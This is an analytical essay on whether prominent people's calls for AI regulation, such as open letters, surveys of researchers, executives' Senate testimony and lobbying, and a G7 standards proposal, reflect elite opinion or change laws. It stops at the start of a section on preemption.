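# Public figures' calls for AI regulation: what they show about elite opinion and whether they change laws

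## Who has called for AI regulation, and what it would mean for a call to work

AI regulation is the body of laws and official rules that govern how companies build, test, sell and use artificial intelligence. Since 2023, many prominent people have asked governments for more of it, including former presidents and prime ministers, the heads of the largest AI companies, Nobel laureates, actors and broadcasters. Their requests range from general "guardrails" to a ban on building systems more intelligent than people. Other equally prominent people have asked governments to leave the technology alone.

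Calls for AI regulation have not clearly led legislatures to act. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that the US Congress had so far done little to rein in the industry, even as some of the industry's own leaders warned of catastrophe (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Whether such calls change laws is a separate question from what they reveal about the views of influential people in general.

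A *public call* is a statement by a prominent person or group, addressed to the public or to governments, that asks governments to regulate AI or to refrain from regulating it. To political scientists, an *elite* is a person whose office, former office, wealth, expertise or fame gives their political statements unusual reach. *Elite opinion* is the distribution of views among all such people, including the many who never sign anything. An *elite cue* is a signal of where a known person or party stands, which others use to form their own view. For example, a voter with no opinion on licences for AI models may form one from Elon Musk's position because they already have a firm opinion of him. *Agenda-setting* is influence over which issues get attention, but not over what is decided about them. If an open letter prompts a senator to hold a hearing on AI, but the senator then votes against every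 AI bill, the letter has helped set the agenda without changing the senator's votes.

### Three kinds of speaker

Former heads of government know how laws are made and usually have no AI product to sell. But they no longer have a formal role in making laws, and many have a party affiliation that puts off half the audience. Barack Obama, who issued a statement in September 2026, is the most prominent American example. Former heads of state mostly belong in the same group. The Elders, a group of former leaders, joined a February 2024 open letter, listed by the Future of Life Institute, that named ungoverned AI among several threats to humanity.

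Industry leaders know the systems best and stand to gain or lose from the rules they request. Most well-known industry leaders are American or British, though the founder of the Chinese company Z.ai signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines as an individual. Scientists and commentators bring expertise or an audience and typically have less money at stake.

The groups calling for regulation overlap. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as "AI Scientists" and Sam Altman of OpenAI among "Other Notable Figures", although all three run AI companies. Anton Korinek, an economist who helped organise a 2026 letter, is a University of Virginia professor on leave at Anthropic. A reader who wants to discount a statement for self-interest therefore has to look up each person's position rather than rely on the label.

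### The main collective statements

Some of the best-known calls come from individuals. *‘We Must Act Now’* (2026), a briefing by the law firm CMS, mentions Pope Leo XIV's encyclical and a 38-page essay by Amodei. Collective statements are easier to compare, because each has a single text and a list of names.

Four of these calls were made between 2023 and 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, organised the "pause letter" of March 2023 and explained its demands in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement on extinction risk with its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organised a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. *Prominent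 Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the text and leading signatories, and Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) gives the date. Korinek and three colleagues launched the economists' letter of July 2026 through the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

The number of signatures on an open letter depends on when they are counted. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 names on the pause letter at its release, and less than two months later Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, put the total above 50,000. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that the economists' letter grew from 200 names to nearly 2,000 in two days.

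| Date | Statement and source | Who signed | What they asked for | Whom they asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | "Pause Giant AI Experiments" (Future of Life Institute) | Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the heads of two smaller AI companies, many academics | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model | All AI labs; governments if the labs did not act quickly |
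| 30 May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk (Center for AI Safety) | AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; nobody from Meta's leadership | Treatment of extinction risk from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | Nobody in particular |
| 22 October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence (Hardin) | Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak; former Trump adviser Steve Bannon; Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice; former Irish president Mary Robinson | A prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it | Nobody by name, though only governments can prohibit |
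| 13 July 2026 | "We Must Act Now" (Stanford Digital Economy Lab) | Sixteen Nobel laureates, economists of left and right, technology executives | Research on the economics of AI, and "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer it | Economists, policymakers and technology leaders |

Only the pause letter specified an action, a minimum duration and who should act first. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not agree on a pause quickly (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). The extinction statement proposes no policy. Its organisers wanted to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts take the severe risks seriously, so that a worried scientist or official would know that others were worried too.

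Vague wording attracts more signatories. Those who signed the July 2026 letter range from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right, and Axios attributed this breadth to the organisers keeping the text "tight and vague". The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed (Lichtenberg, 2026). The letter does not use the word "regulation", but SiliconANGLE covered it in an article titled *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI* (2026). John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected that the signatories wanted policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing". His reply is itself a public call, against regulation. It also points to a practical weakness in the letter, which is that a legislator who agreed with all of it would still not know what to draft.

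Even a firmly worded statement can leave unclear what its signers want. The superintelligence statement calls for a "prohibition", but Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and took it as a requirement for adequate safety measures.

### What counts as success

The letter of March 2023 failed on its own terms, because no six-month pause followed. Struckman and Kupiec, writing for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 early signatories, received contributions from 37 and spoke with 21 of those. Almost none of these signatories had signed with much hope of a pause. They wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public, and to encourage caution. One, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". The sample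 is too small and self-selected to establish what most signatories thought, but the responses make it risky to judge a call only by whether its literal demand was met.

A call can attract attention without changing a law. It changed a law only if the law would otherwise have been different, later, or absent. That difference is the call's *counterfactual influence*, and showing that the law came after the call does not establish it. When The Philadelphia Inquirer reported the pause letter, European Union lawmakers were already negotiating sweeping AI rules, and the British government had that same day published a paper promising to avoid "heavy-handed legislation". Crediting the letter with the later European rules therefore requires showing what it added to those negotiations.

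Two days after the press coverage, the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, wrote that it had "added to momentum for action". The institute noted that in the same week an advocacy group had asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, had urged governments to adopt its ethics framework. Both steps may well have been in preparation before the letter appeared, so they are weak evidence of its influence. The institute also wrote that UNESCO had used the letter to press its member states, which is better evidence because it describes a direct use of the letter.

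### The stages between a call and a law

In the US Congress a proposal passes through roughly seven stages, and different people control each of them.

1. **Public attention.** Journalists cover the issue and voters begin to mention it. No official has to do anything.
2. **Hearings.** A committee chair invites witnesses to testify. Hearings produce a public record and sometimes a headline, but no legal obligation on AI companies. They can come before or after a bill exists.
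3. **Bill text.** A member of either chamber writes a proposal as law and introduces it. One member is enough.
4. **Committee.** The chamber refers the bill to a committee with authority over the subject. The chair decides whether members will debate, amend and vote on it. Most bills end here.
5. **Floor vote.** Party leaders schedule a vote of the whole chamber. The Senate normally needs 60 of its 100 members to end debate, and both chambers must pass identical text.
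6. **Signature.** The president signs the bill or vetoes it. Two thirds of each chamber can override a veto.
7. **Enforcement.** An agency writes detailed rules, hires staff and brings cases, and courts may block any of it. A law that nobody enforces changes little.

The steps differ elsewhere. In the European Union, the Commission drafts laws, which the Parliament and the member states' governments then amend and adopt. In Britain, the government controls most of the parliamentary timetable. In both, as in Washington, the later stages require more people's consent than the early ones.

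The pause letter got as far as the text of an American bill, and no further. On 25 March 2026, three years after the letter, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) in the U.S. Senate. In the bill's findings, the opening section in which a sponsor gives reasons, Sanders quotes the letter's central demand at length. He also quotes the October 2025 call for a prohibition and remarks by Musk, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei.

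The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee the same day. Legisletter's *S. 4214* (2026), a bill-tracking page, showed no cosponsors in April, and LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026) lists the bill as pending in that committee, with the referral as the latest action. A House version, introduced on 24 June, was also pending in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026). LegiScan marks both bills as 25% complete, which measures the formal steps completed rather than the chance of passing.

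Sanders's bill also differs from what the 2023 signatories wanted, which was for companies to stop training the most powerful models for six months. The bill would stop the construction and upgrading of large AI data centres, with no end date, until Congress passed laws on product approval, jobs, electricity bills and several other matters. Sanders's office still describes this in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". The bill quotes Hassabis and Amodei in support, but they had said they would favour slowing down if other countries did too. The American moratorium would apply whether or not other countries slowed down, although the bill would bar exports of computing hardware for AI to countries without comparable laws.

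The quotations also don't prove that the letter influenced Sanders, because he would have quoted the same people if he had wanted a moratorium all along.

### The claim as five premises

People who say that prominent calls change AI laws are usually making several claims at once:

1. **The call reflects elite opinion.** The speakers believe what they say, and others of their standing largely share the view.
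2. **It moves the public.** People who hear of the call come to favour regulation more, or to care more about it.
3. **It puts the issue on the agenda.** Legislators and journalists give AI regulation time that they would have given to something else.
4. **It moves legislators.** Some of them change how they vote, which bills they sponsor, or what they will accept in a compromise.
5. **It changes what the legislature enacts.** A law passes that would otherwise have failed, or passes with different contents. For a call against regulation, success may mean that a bill dies or comes out weaker.

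Premise 1 matters mainly when a call is read as evidence of what influential people think. Whether the call changes a law is a separate question, because half a dozen unrepresentative billionaires could still change one, and a statement that perfectly captured elite opinion could have no effect.

Premise 2 describes one of several routes to a law. A company head can call a committee chair, a scientist can testify or help a senator's staff with a draft, and a donor can threaten to fund a rival. Legislators also take cues from experts they trust or from senior figures in their party. Ted Lieu, a sitting member of the House of Representatives, signed the extinction statement in 2023, so the issue reached at least one legislator without any help from public opinion. His signature doesn't show that the statement persuaded him, since he may have agreed with it already. An experiment that found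 no effect of prominent speakers on voters would therefore rule out only the route through public opinion.

A large effect on voters would not be enough either, because their views still have to reach the people who write laws. One channel is official consultations, in which both citizens and organisations take part. *Lost in Translation: Policymakers are not really listening to Citizen Concerns about AI* (2025) examines consultations on AI policy in three countries. In Australia, individuals made up 36% of the respondents, and most of the rest were firms, research bodies, charities and trade associations.

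Either of premises 3 and 4 can also hold without the other. A call might force a vote on a bill that a majority already supported, changing the law without changing anyone's mind. Or it might win over many legislators on a bill that party leaders never schedule. When a law does depend on several steps, strong evidence for one of them is not enough to show that a call will produce the law. Suppose, for illustration, that a call has an even chance of getting a bill considered, that the bill then has an even chance of winning enough votes, and that if it wins them it has an even chance of surviving the president and the courts. The call then has a one-in-eight chance of leading to a working law.

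Opponents of regulation have an advantage because a new law has to pass every stage of the legislative process, and they only need to stop it at one. A committee chair who never schedules a vote can block a bill as effectively as a veto.

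## What a public call reveals about elite opinion

A scientist may sign an open letter on AI that she only half believes, and a thousand sincere signatures may come from a small part of a large profession. So readers can be wrong when they infer, as they tend to, that the signatories believe the text and that most of their colleagues agree with it.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. Cheap talk can still be informative when speaker and listener want the same thing. A friend who says she will wait at the north entrance has no reason to lie. But the listener learns little when the speaker would gain from making the statement even if it were false. A retired politician who wants to stay in the news gives up nothing by calling for "guardrails" on AI, however carefully she has studied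 the issue.

A *costly signal* is a statement that could lose the speaker money, a job, or standing in a party or profession. It is informative because someone who didn't mean it would be unlikely to take that risk. An advocacy group that raises its funds from people worried about AI will call for regulation in almost any circumstances, so its call is weak evidence. An engineer at an AI company has a reason to keep quiet, because her shares may lose value if regulators slow the company down. If she speaks up anyway, something has probably outweighed that reason. Party standing can also be a reason to keep quiet, so a call for new federal rules is stronger evidence when it comes from a senator who has spent a career opposing them.

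Outsiders often can't tell how much people stand to lose by signing a public statement. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable models, signed one called "Pacing the Frontier". *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the signatory list made on 28 July by a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. That nearly a quarter withheld their names suggests that they saw some risk in signing, which the other 867 accepted. The risk may have been small, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the extinction statement three years earlier, and employees don't need much courage to agree with their boss. It is even harder to tell what company heads stand to lose, since a rule that looks costly for their firm may cost its rivals more.

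### A worked example

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much the cost of a statement can matter. The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose a listener thinks it as likely as not that most AI experts favour regulation, a probability of 0.5. Several hundred experts then publish a letter asking for it. She thinks such a letter would appear with probability 0.9 if most experts favoured regulation, and with probability 0.7 if they did not. Her new probability is

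(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.45 / 0.80 ≈ 0.56

So she has learned very little. Now suppose that instead of the letter she hears an expert call for regulation against the expert's own interest. She would expect to hear this with probability 0.4 if most experts favoured regulation, and 0.1 if they did not. Her new probability is

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.8

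How far the listener should update depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which is 4 for the statement against interest and about 1.3 for the letter. A statement can harm the speaker and still be no evidence of what others think. A habitual dissenter, for example, might call for regulation with probability 0.1 whatever her colleagues think. Even if her statement did her great harm, the listener should stay at 0.5.

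By the same arithmetic, if the listener expected a letter and none appeared, she should lower her estimate from 0.5 to 0.25. Where open letters are routine, the absence of one would be more informative than another letter.

With these numbers, six independent letters would be slightly stronger evidence than one statement against interest, but the real letters are not independent because they share signatories. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed both the 2023 extinction statement and the 2025 superintelligence statement, and Steve Wozniak signed both the pause letter and the 2025 statement. Counting each letter as fresh evidence therefore partly counts the same people again.

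A probability of 0.7 for a letter that most experts disagree with is plausible because the field is so large. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) identified 165,226 people who had written at least one AI-related paper posted to a large online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. One per cent of them is about 1,650 people. That is more than the number of names on the pause letter at its release, and many of those names did not belong to AI researchers.

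### Who ends up on the list

Organisers choose whom to approach, and they have good reason to start with people likely to agree. According to Struckman and Kupiec, the Future of Life Institute contacted top researchers and industry figures weeks before it published the pause letter, and collected hundreds of signatures that way. The published list names only those who signed, so readers cannot tell why anyone else is missing. Some may have thought the danger imaginary, wanted a stronger text, had a nervous employer, or never received the email. The same uncertainty applies to Meta's leaders, who were conspicuously absent from the extinction statement.

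Vague wording helped bring economists of left and right together in July 2026, but it also hides disagreement. Suppose that out of 300 economists, 100 want licences for AI models, 100 want a tax on computing power and 100 want only more research. A letter calling for licences would get 100 signatures, while one calling for "guardrails and institutions" might get all 300. Readers of the second letter couldn't tell that two thirds of its signatories don't want licences. The longer list would look like stronger evidence of agreement, but the organisers would have got it by leaving out whatever the signatories disagreed about.

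The pause letter was unusually specific, but it still hid a good deal of disagreement among its signatories. Struckman and Kupiec emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses, along with nearly every early signatory linked to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The 37 who contributed ranged from retired academics to chief executives. All the interviewees agreed with the letter to some extent and thought it valuable, but a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of it describe. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole text. Benjamin Rosman, who works on robotics and machine learning, described the general attitude: "Obviously you don't agree with everything when you sign a document like this."

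Their motives differed as well. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, because a firm that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach governments: "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." James Koppel, a software researcher who worried most about human extinction, said he would do a lot to persuade even one person to take the risk more seriously.

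None of them would have left AI entirely to the free market, but they disagreed about how to regulate it. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, wanted outsiders to be able to inspect training data but did not want OpenAI to stop its work. Vardi and two others raised the idea, with varying certainty, of controls like those on nuclear and biological weapons. Koppel thought nobody could safely build anything more powerful than GPT-4. A signature on the pause letter was therefore decent evidence that the signatory wanted some significant regulation, but not that they wanted a pause.

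Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that these interviews also have a selection problem. The interviews leave out people who shared the letter's caution but rejected its remedy, and people who rejected both.

Self-selected groups can hold very unrepresentative views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers 89 people polled before and after a lecture at Harvard University. Before the lecture, their average estimate of the risk was 50.5%. The median in a large 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Academics in the audience gave much the same answers as everyone else, although there were only 25 of them. Choosing to attend the lecture seems to have predicted people's views better than holding a university post did.

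### What researchers say when someone else picks the sample

Survey researchers invite people without knowing their opinions and count those who disagree. In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 randomly chosen authors from their list and received 4,260 usable responses. Of these respondents, 87% thought the benefits outweighed or roughly matched the risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater.

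O'Donovan and colleagues also asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 11% of the answers concerned malicious use, 10% misuse, 9% misinformation and 7% jobs. Only 3% concerned existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparably irreversible catastrophe. They see these results as a corrective to a public debate dominated by a few powerful voices.

The 3% figure for existential risk may miss people with related fears, because the coders had separate categories for "alignment and control" (4%), "advanced AI" (2%), unspecified "safety" fears (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1%). Adding these to existential risk gives at most 12%, since one answer could fall into several categories. That is still a small minority, but about as large as the share who named malicious use.

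The question also asked for a single top worry, and people can take a risk seriously without ranking it first. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers for probabilities instead (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a one-in-ten chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, although 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad. The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10%, expect things to go well, and still name fraud as her main worry.

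Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers whom Grace and colleagues invited, but he objected to this way of asking and declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task. Katja Grace, who runs the surveys at the research project AI Impacts, replied to critics of the method in the project's *FAQ* that her surveys ask about extinction in several ways. In 2023 the median answer was 10% when the question was about people failing to control advanced AI, and 5% for the other versions. This is a fair answer to the charge that one loaded phrase produced the result,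 but it does not address Dietterich's refusal. If sceptics decline because they reject the premise, rewording the questions will not recover their answers.

Surveys suffer from selection too. About 14% of the researchers Grace and colleagues invited took part, and O'Donovan and colleagues analysed responses from about 4% of the researchers they invited. But readers of a survey, unlike readers of an open letter, know how many people did not answer and can discount the results accordingly.

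Neither survey directly asked whether governments should regulate AI more. The closest evidence is a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise it as showing that experts and the public both wanted more regulation. Among the researchers they surveyed themselves, only one in four would let companies train models on any publicly available text or images, and about two thirds held the creators of AI systems responsible for the systems' effects.

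Support for regulation varies a great deal with the proposed rule. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports what roughly 250 AI researchers thought governments should do about AI systems that might have experiences of their own, on a scale from −2 to 2. On average, the researchers rejected a ban (−0.91), rejected never regulating even more firmly (−1.17), and were almost exactly neutral on regulating now (−0.09). The subject is narrow and unusual, but the results show how the same group can oppose both "no regulation ever" and most of the specific regulations on offer. On the evidence available, the open letters accurately reflect that experts generally want some rules, but are a much poorer guide to which rules they want or which dangers they would deal with first.

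These figures are also getting old. O'Donovan and colleagues collected their answers in the summer of 2024, though they published their full results in March 2025 and their paper on researchers' worries a year later. The most recent round of Grace's survey, which AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", is also from 2024. AI systems have improved a lot since then, and researchers may well have changed their minds.

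Newer studies have smaller and more selective samples. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical about explosive growth in AI abilities than staff of the frontier companies were. That difference may explain part of the gap between the letters and the surveys, because company scientists are prominent among the letters' signatories but scarce in the survey samples. Only nine of the 272 experts on the panel for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said they worked for a frontier AI company.

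### Officials and security professionals

AI researchers are only one elite, and they don't make laws. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) surveyed people closer to lawmaking, with 524 respondents in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 75% to 84% among Democrats, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. Each wave used a separate sample, so the figures can't show whether any particular official changed their mind. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is at least as good an explanation for the rise as any open letter.

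In 2022, a Republican official who called for AI regulation was departing from the majority view among Republican respondents. A year later, the same official would have agreed with two-thirds of them. A statement that goes against the speaker's party can quickly become less surprising, and therefore less informative, even if journalists still report it as a break with the party. However, the respondents were local officials, whose views may differ from those of members of Congress, and supporting regulation in general doesn't commit anyone to a particular bill.

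*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a survey of national security professionals, another group with influence in Washington. Respondents included former under secretaries and retired generals and admirals. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing global AI leadership. This suggests that serious concern extends well beyond the people who usually sign letters. But the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, supported the survey, and a replication with a different funder would be stronger evidence.

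### Do the letters misrepresent experts?

Several of the University College London researchers who ran the 2024 survey think that public debate gives a false picture of their field. Tech Brew (2025) quotes their complaint that the range of views is "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people". The first finding listed for their full report, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), is that "researchers do not speak with one voice".

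Defenders of the letters can reply that a letter shows that some experts share a concern, even if it doesn't show how many. The signatures of Hinton and Bengio are enough to show a legislator that some serious scientists worry about human extinction. The organisers of the extinction statement were fairly careful, since they referred to a growing number of experts and not to a majority. But a list can't establish even that the number is growing, because a second list may be longer than the first only because the organisers sent more emails.

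The reply works for what the organisers claimed, but other people use the signatures to claim more. Sanders, for instance, used the pause letter to support his data centre moratorium, though some signatories did not think even a six-month pause was the right step.

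## When company leaders ask to be regulated

Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed the 2023 extinction statement, and an AI law would affect their companies more directly than it would affect any professor who signed. People commonly give three explanations for why a company leader would ask for such a law.

A leader who asks for regulation may be sincere. Someone who fears the technology but can't slow down alone without falling behind competitors has reason to want a law that binds everyone. Or the leader may expect a law anyway and want to shape it so that it costs the company little and its rivals more, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. A licence that takes fifty lawyers to obtain is a nuisance for a trillion-dollar company but could put a twenty-person company out of business. The remaining explanation is that the leader wants to delay regulation. A leader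 who asks for an ambitious law in general terms looks responsible and can still oppose each actual bill as the wrong one.

All three explanations predict the same speech from a company's leader, but different lobbying by the company once a bill contains definitions, duties and fines that a lawyer can apply to it.

| Explanation | What the company should do once a bill has text | What would count against the explanation |
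|---|---|---|
| Sincere warning | Support a binding bill close to what its leader asked for, including the parts that cost it money | Lobbying to exempt its own products |
| Shaping the rules | Accept the bill but seek amendments that spare its own products or burden its rivals | Support for duties that cost it more than they cost its rivals |
| Delay | Praise the aim, oppose the text, and propose voluntary standards, more study or a body that does not exist yet | Support for a binding bill that is likely to pass |

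Opposing one bill is weak evidence that a company's call for regulation was insincere, because a company that wants regulation can still dislike a badly drafted bill. If it proposes alternative wording that would bind it just as firmly, its objection is probably about the drafting. Motives within a company can also be mixed, since a chief executive who is frightened may employ lobbyists whose job is to keep costs down.

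*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the delay explanation some historical support. It describes a "deny and delay" playbook from the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which industries promoted biased science and argued that there was not yet enough evidence to act. Casper and his co-authors worry that calls for "evidence-based" AI policy could serve the same purpose. They found that five of the seventeen people who wrote one such call, published in 2024, had industry ties that it did not disclose. But tobacco companies denied that their product was dangerous, whereas the heads of AI companies often say that theirs could be catastrophic, so if they are trying to delay regulation, they are doing it by disputing each remedy rather than the danger.

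### Zuckerberg's call for internet rules

In March 2019 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, wrote in The Washington Post that the internet needed new rules on harmful content, the integrity of elections, privacy, and people's ability to move their data between services. Facebook was under pressure at the time. A year earlier, newspapers had revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, and in July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion over privacy.

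In the five years after the article, Congress passed no general law on any of the four subjects. It came closest on privacy in July 2022, when a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2, but the bill never reached the floor. Even Facebook's endorsement of a specific bill, the Honest Ads Act, in 2018 did not get it passed. That bill would have made platforms keep public records of who paid for political advertising.

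It is hard to tell from this what Facebook wanted. Zuckerberg recommended the European Union's data protection law as a model, and Facebook had already paid to comply with it, which fits the explanation that companies ask for regulation in order to shape it. In 2021 he suggested to Congress that platforms should have to maintain adequate systems for removing unlawful content in order to keep their legal immunity for what users post. Facebook already had such systems, but he also suggested adjusting the requirement to a platform's size, which would have made it easier on small rivals. No law followed, as a company seeking delay would have hoped, but Congress fails to pass most bills whatever companies want.

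### Altman in Washington and Brussels

The case of Altman, the head of OpenAI, is more informative because one legislature already had a draft law. On 16 May 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that government intervention would be "critical" and proposed licensing and testing requirements for AI models before release, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. This request was more specific than most, since an agency that grants licences can also refuse them. Several senators from both parties supported a federal AI agency at the hearing, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

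Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside Altman, disagreed with the proposal for an AI regulator and asked for "precision regulation", the news outlet Cheddar reported. She meant rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Such rules would apply mostly to whoever deploys a model, which is often the developer's customer.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, with strict duties for "high-risk" systems. Perrigo (2023) obtained documents on OpenAI's lobbying over the Act and reported on them in *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. In 2022 the company repeatedly argued to officials that its general-purpose systems, including GPT-3, should not count as high-risk, a label that would have required transparency, traceability and human oversight. Some of OpenAI's proposed amendments appeared in the version that the European Parliament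 approved in June 2023.

OpenAI's leader, Sam Altman, asked for licences in Washington when there was no licensing bill, but the company had sought an exemption from the bill under consideration in Brussels. This counts against his sincerity, though less than it first seems to, because the lobbying came the year before his testimony and he may have changed his mind as the models improved. OpenAI told Perrigo that European policymakers had asked for its comments and that it supported the Act's goal. It is also reasonable to argue that risk depends on use, since the same model can suggest a recipe or screen job applicants.

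About a week after the Senate hearing, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with its AI Act. He withdrew the remark within days. The overall record best fits an attempt to shape regulation, since OpenAI accepted that Europe would have a law and worked to narrow what it covered.

### Six Senate hearings

Altman's appearance opened the first of six hearings on "Oversight of AI" that the same Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed all six, about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. She sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, then grouped passages of one to six lines into recurring themes and noted what the speakers took for granted about AI.

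Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but her list supports this only on a loose definition. She classes eight of the 21 purely as industry representatives, and five more had some other past or present tie to the industry. The remaining eight were four academics, three media executives and one state official. She classes nobody as a current representative of civil society. Three of the eight industry representatives ran small firms that sold tools to make or detect synthetic media, and a law against election deepfakes might well have brought them customers.

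According to Leach, industry witnesses and senators both assumed that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop its development, and that lightly regulated American companies would help defend American values, especially against China. Senators sometimes dropped the witnesses' caveats. For example, Altman said he hoped AI would one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At a later hearing, Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

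The belief that nobody could stop AI also affected what the senators thought they could ask for. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had both signed the pause letter, testified at the second hearing, where Blumenthal said he did not think a pause would happen. Leach concludes that he was unwilling to consider slowing the technology down. She says the same of Altman, but that is hard to reconcile with his proposal for licences, which a regulator could use to slow AI down.

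Leach argues that senators took up these ideas after the industry laid them out, but her examples don't show that the industry spoke first. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing, in May 2023, that there was no way to put the AI genie back in the bottle. The Nvidia executive she quotes using the same image spoke at the third hearing, in September. Senator Chris Coons raised his concern about Chinese AI nearly a year before the company head she quotes warned against China's approach. The senators may have heard these ideas from companies in private, read them in a newspaper, or held them for years.

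Leach also did not compare these hearings with others that had fewer company witnesses, or follow any bill to see whether the testimony changed it. Her analysis is useful evidence of what the people at the hearings took for granted, but it cannot show that the companies' testimony affected any law.

### The standards proposal to the G7

On 17 June 2026, Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and other AI executives joined the G7 leaders for a working lunch in Evian, France. Hassabis proposed an international standards body led by the United States. Amodei asked the governments to "resist the temptation to splinter" by writing conflicting rules. Altman told them, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine."

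Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) called the proposal "obviously self-serving" but still advised the G7 to accept it, provided that governments and civil society help write the standards and that the standards are enforceable. Brookings, a think tank that lists Google and Meta among its donors, warned that purely technical standards would solve the companies' problem and let governments appear to act.

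There are precedents for binding standards. In 1989 the G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force to write rules against money laundering, and financial markets can shut out those who don't comply. National regulators enforce the capital rules that the Basel Committee writes for banks. If the AI executives support such penalties, it will be a good sign that they meant what they said in Evian. If they prefer a company-run body that nobody has to obey, their proposal will look more like an attempt to shape or delay regulation. Hassabis's request alone is consistent with either motive, because a standards body can be binding or voluntary.

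### Why companies ask for preemption

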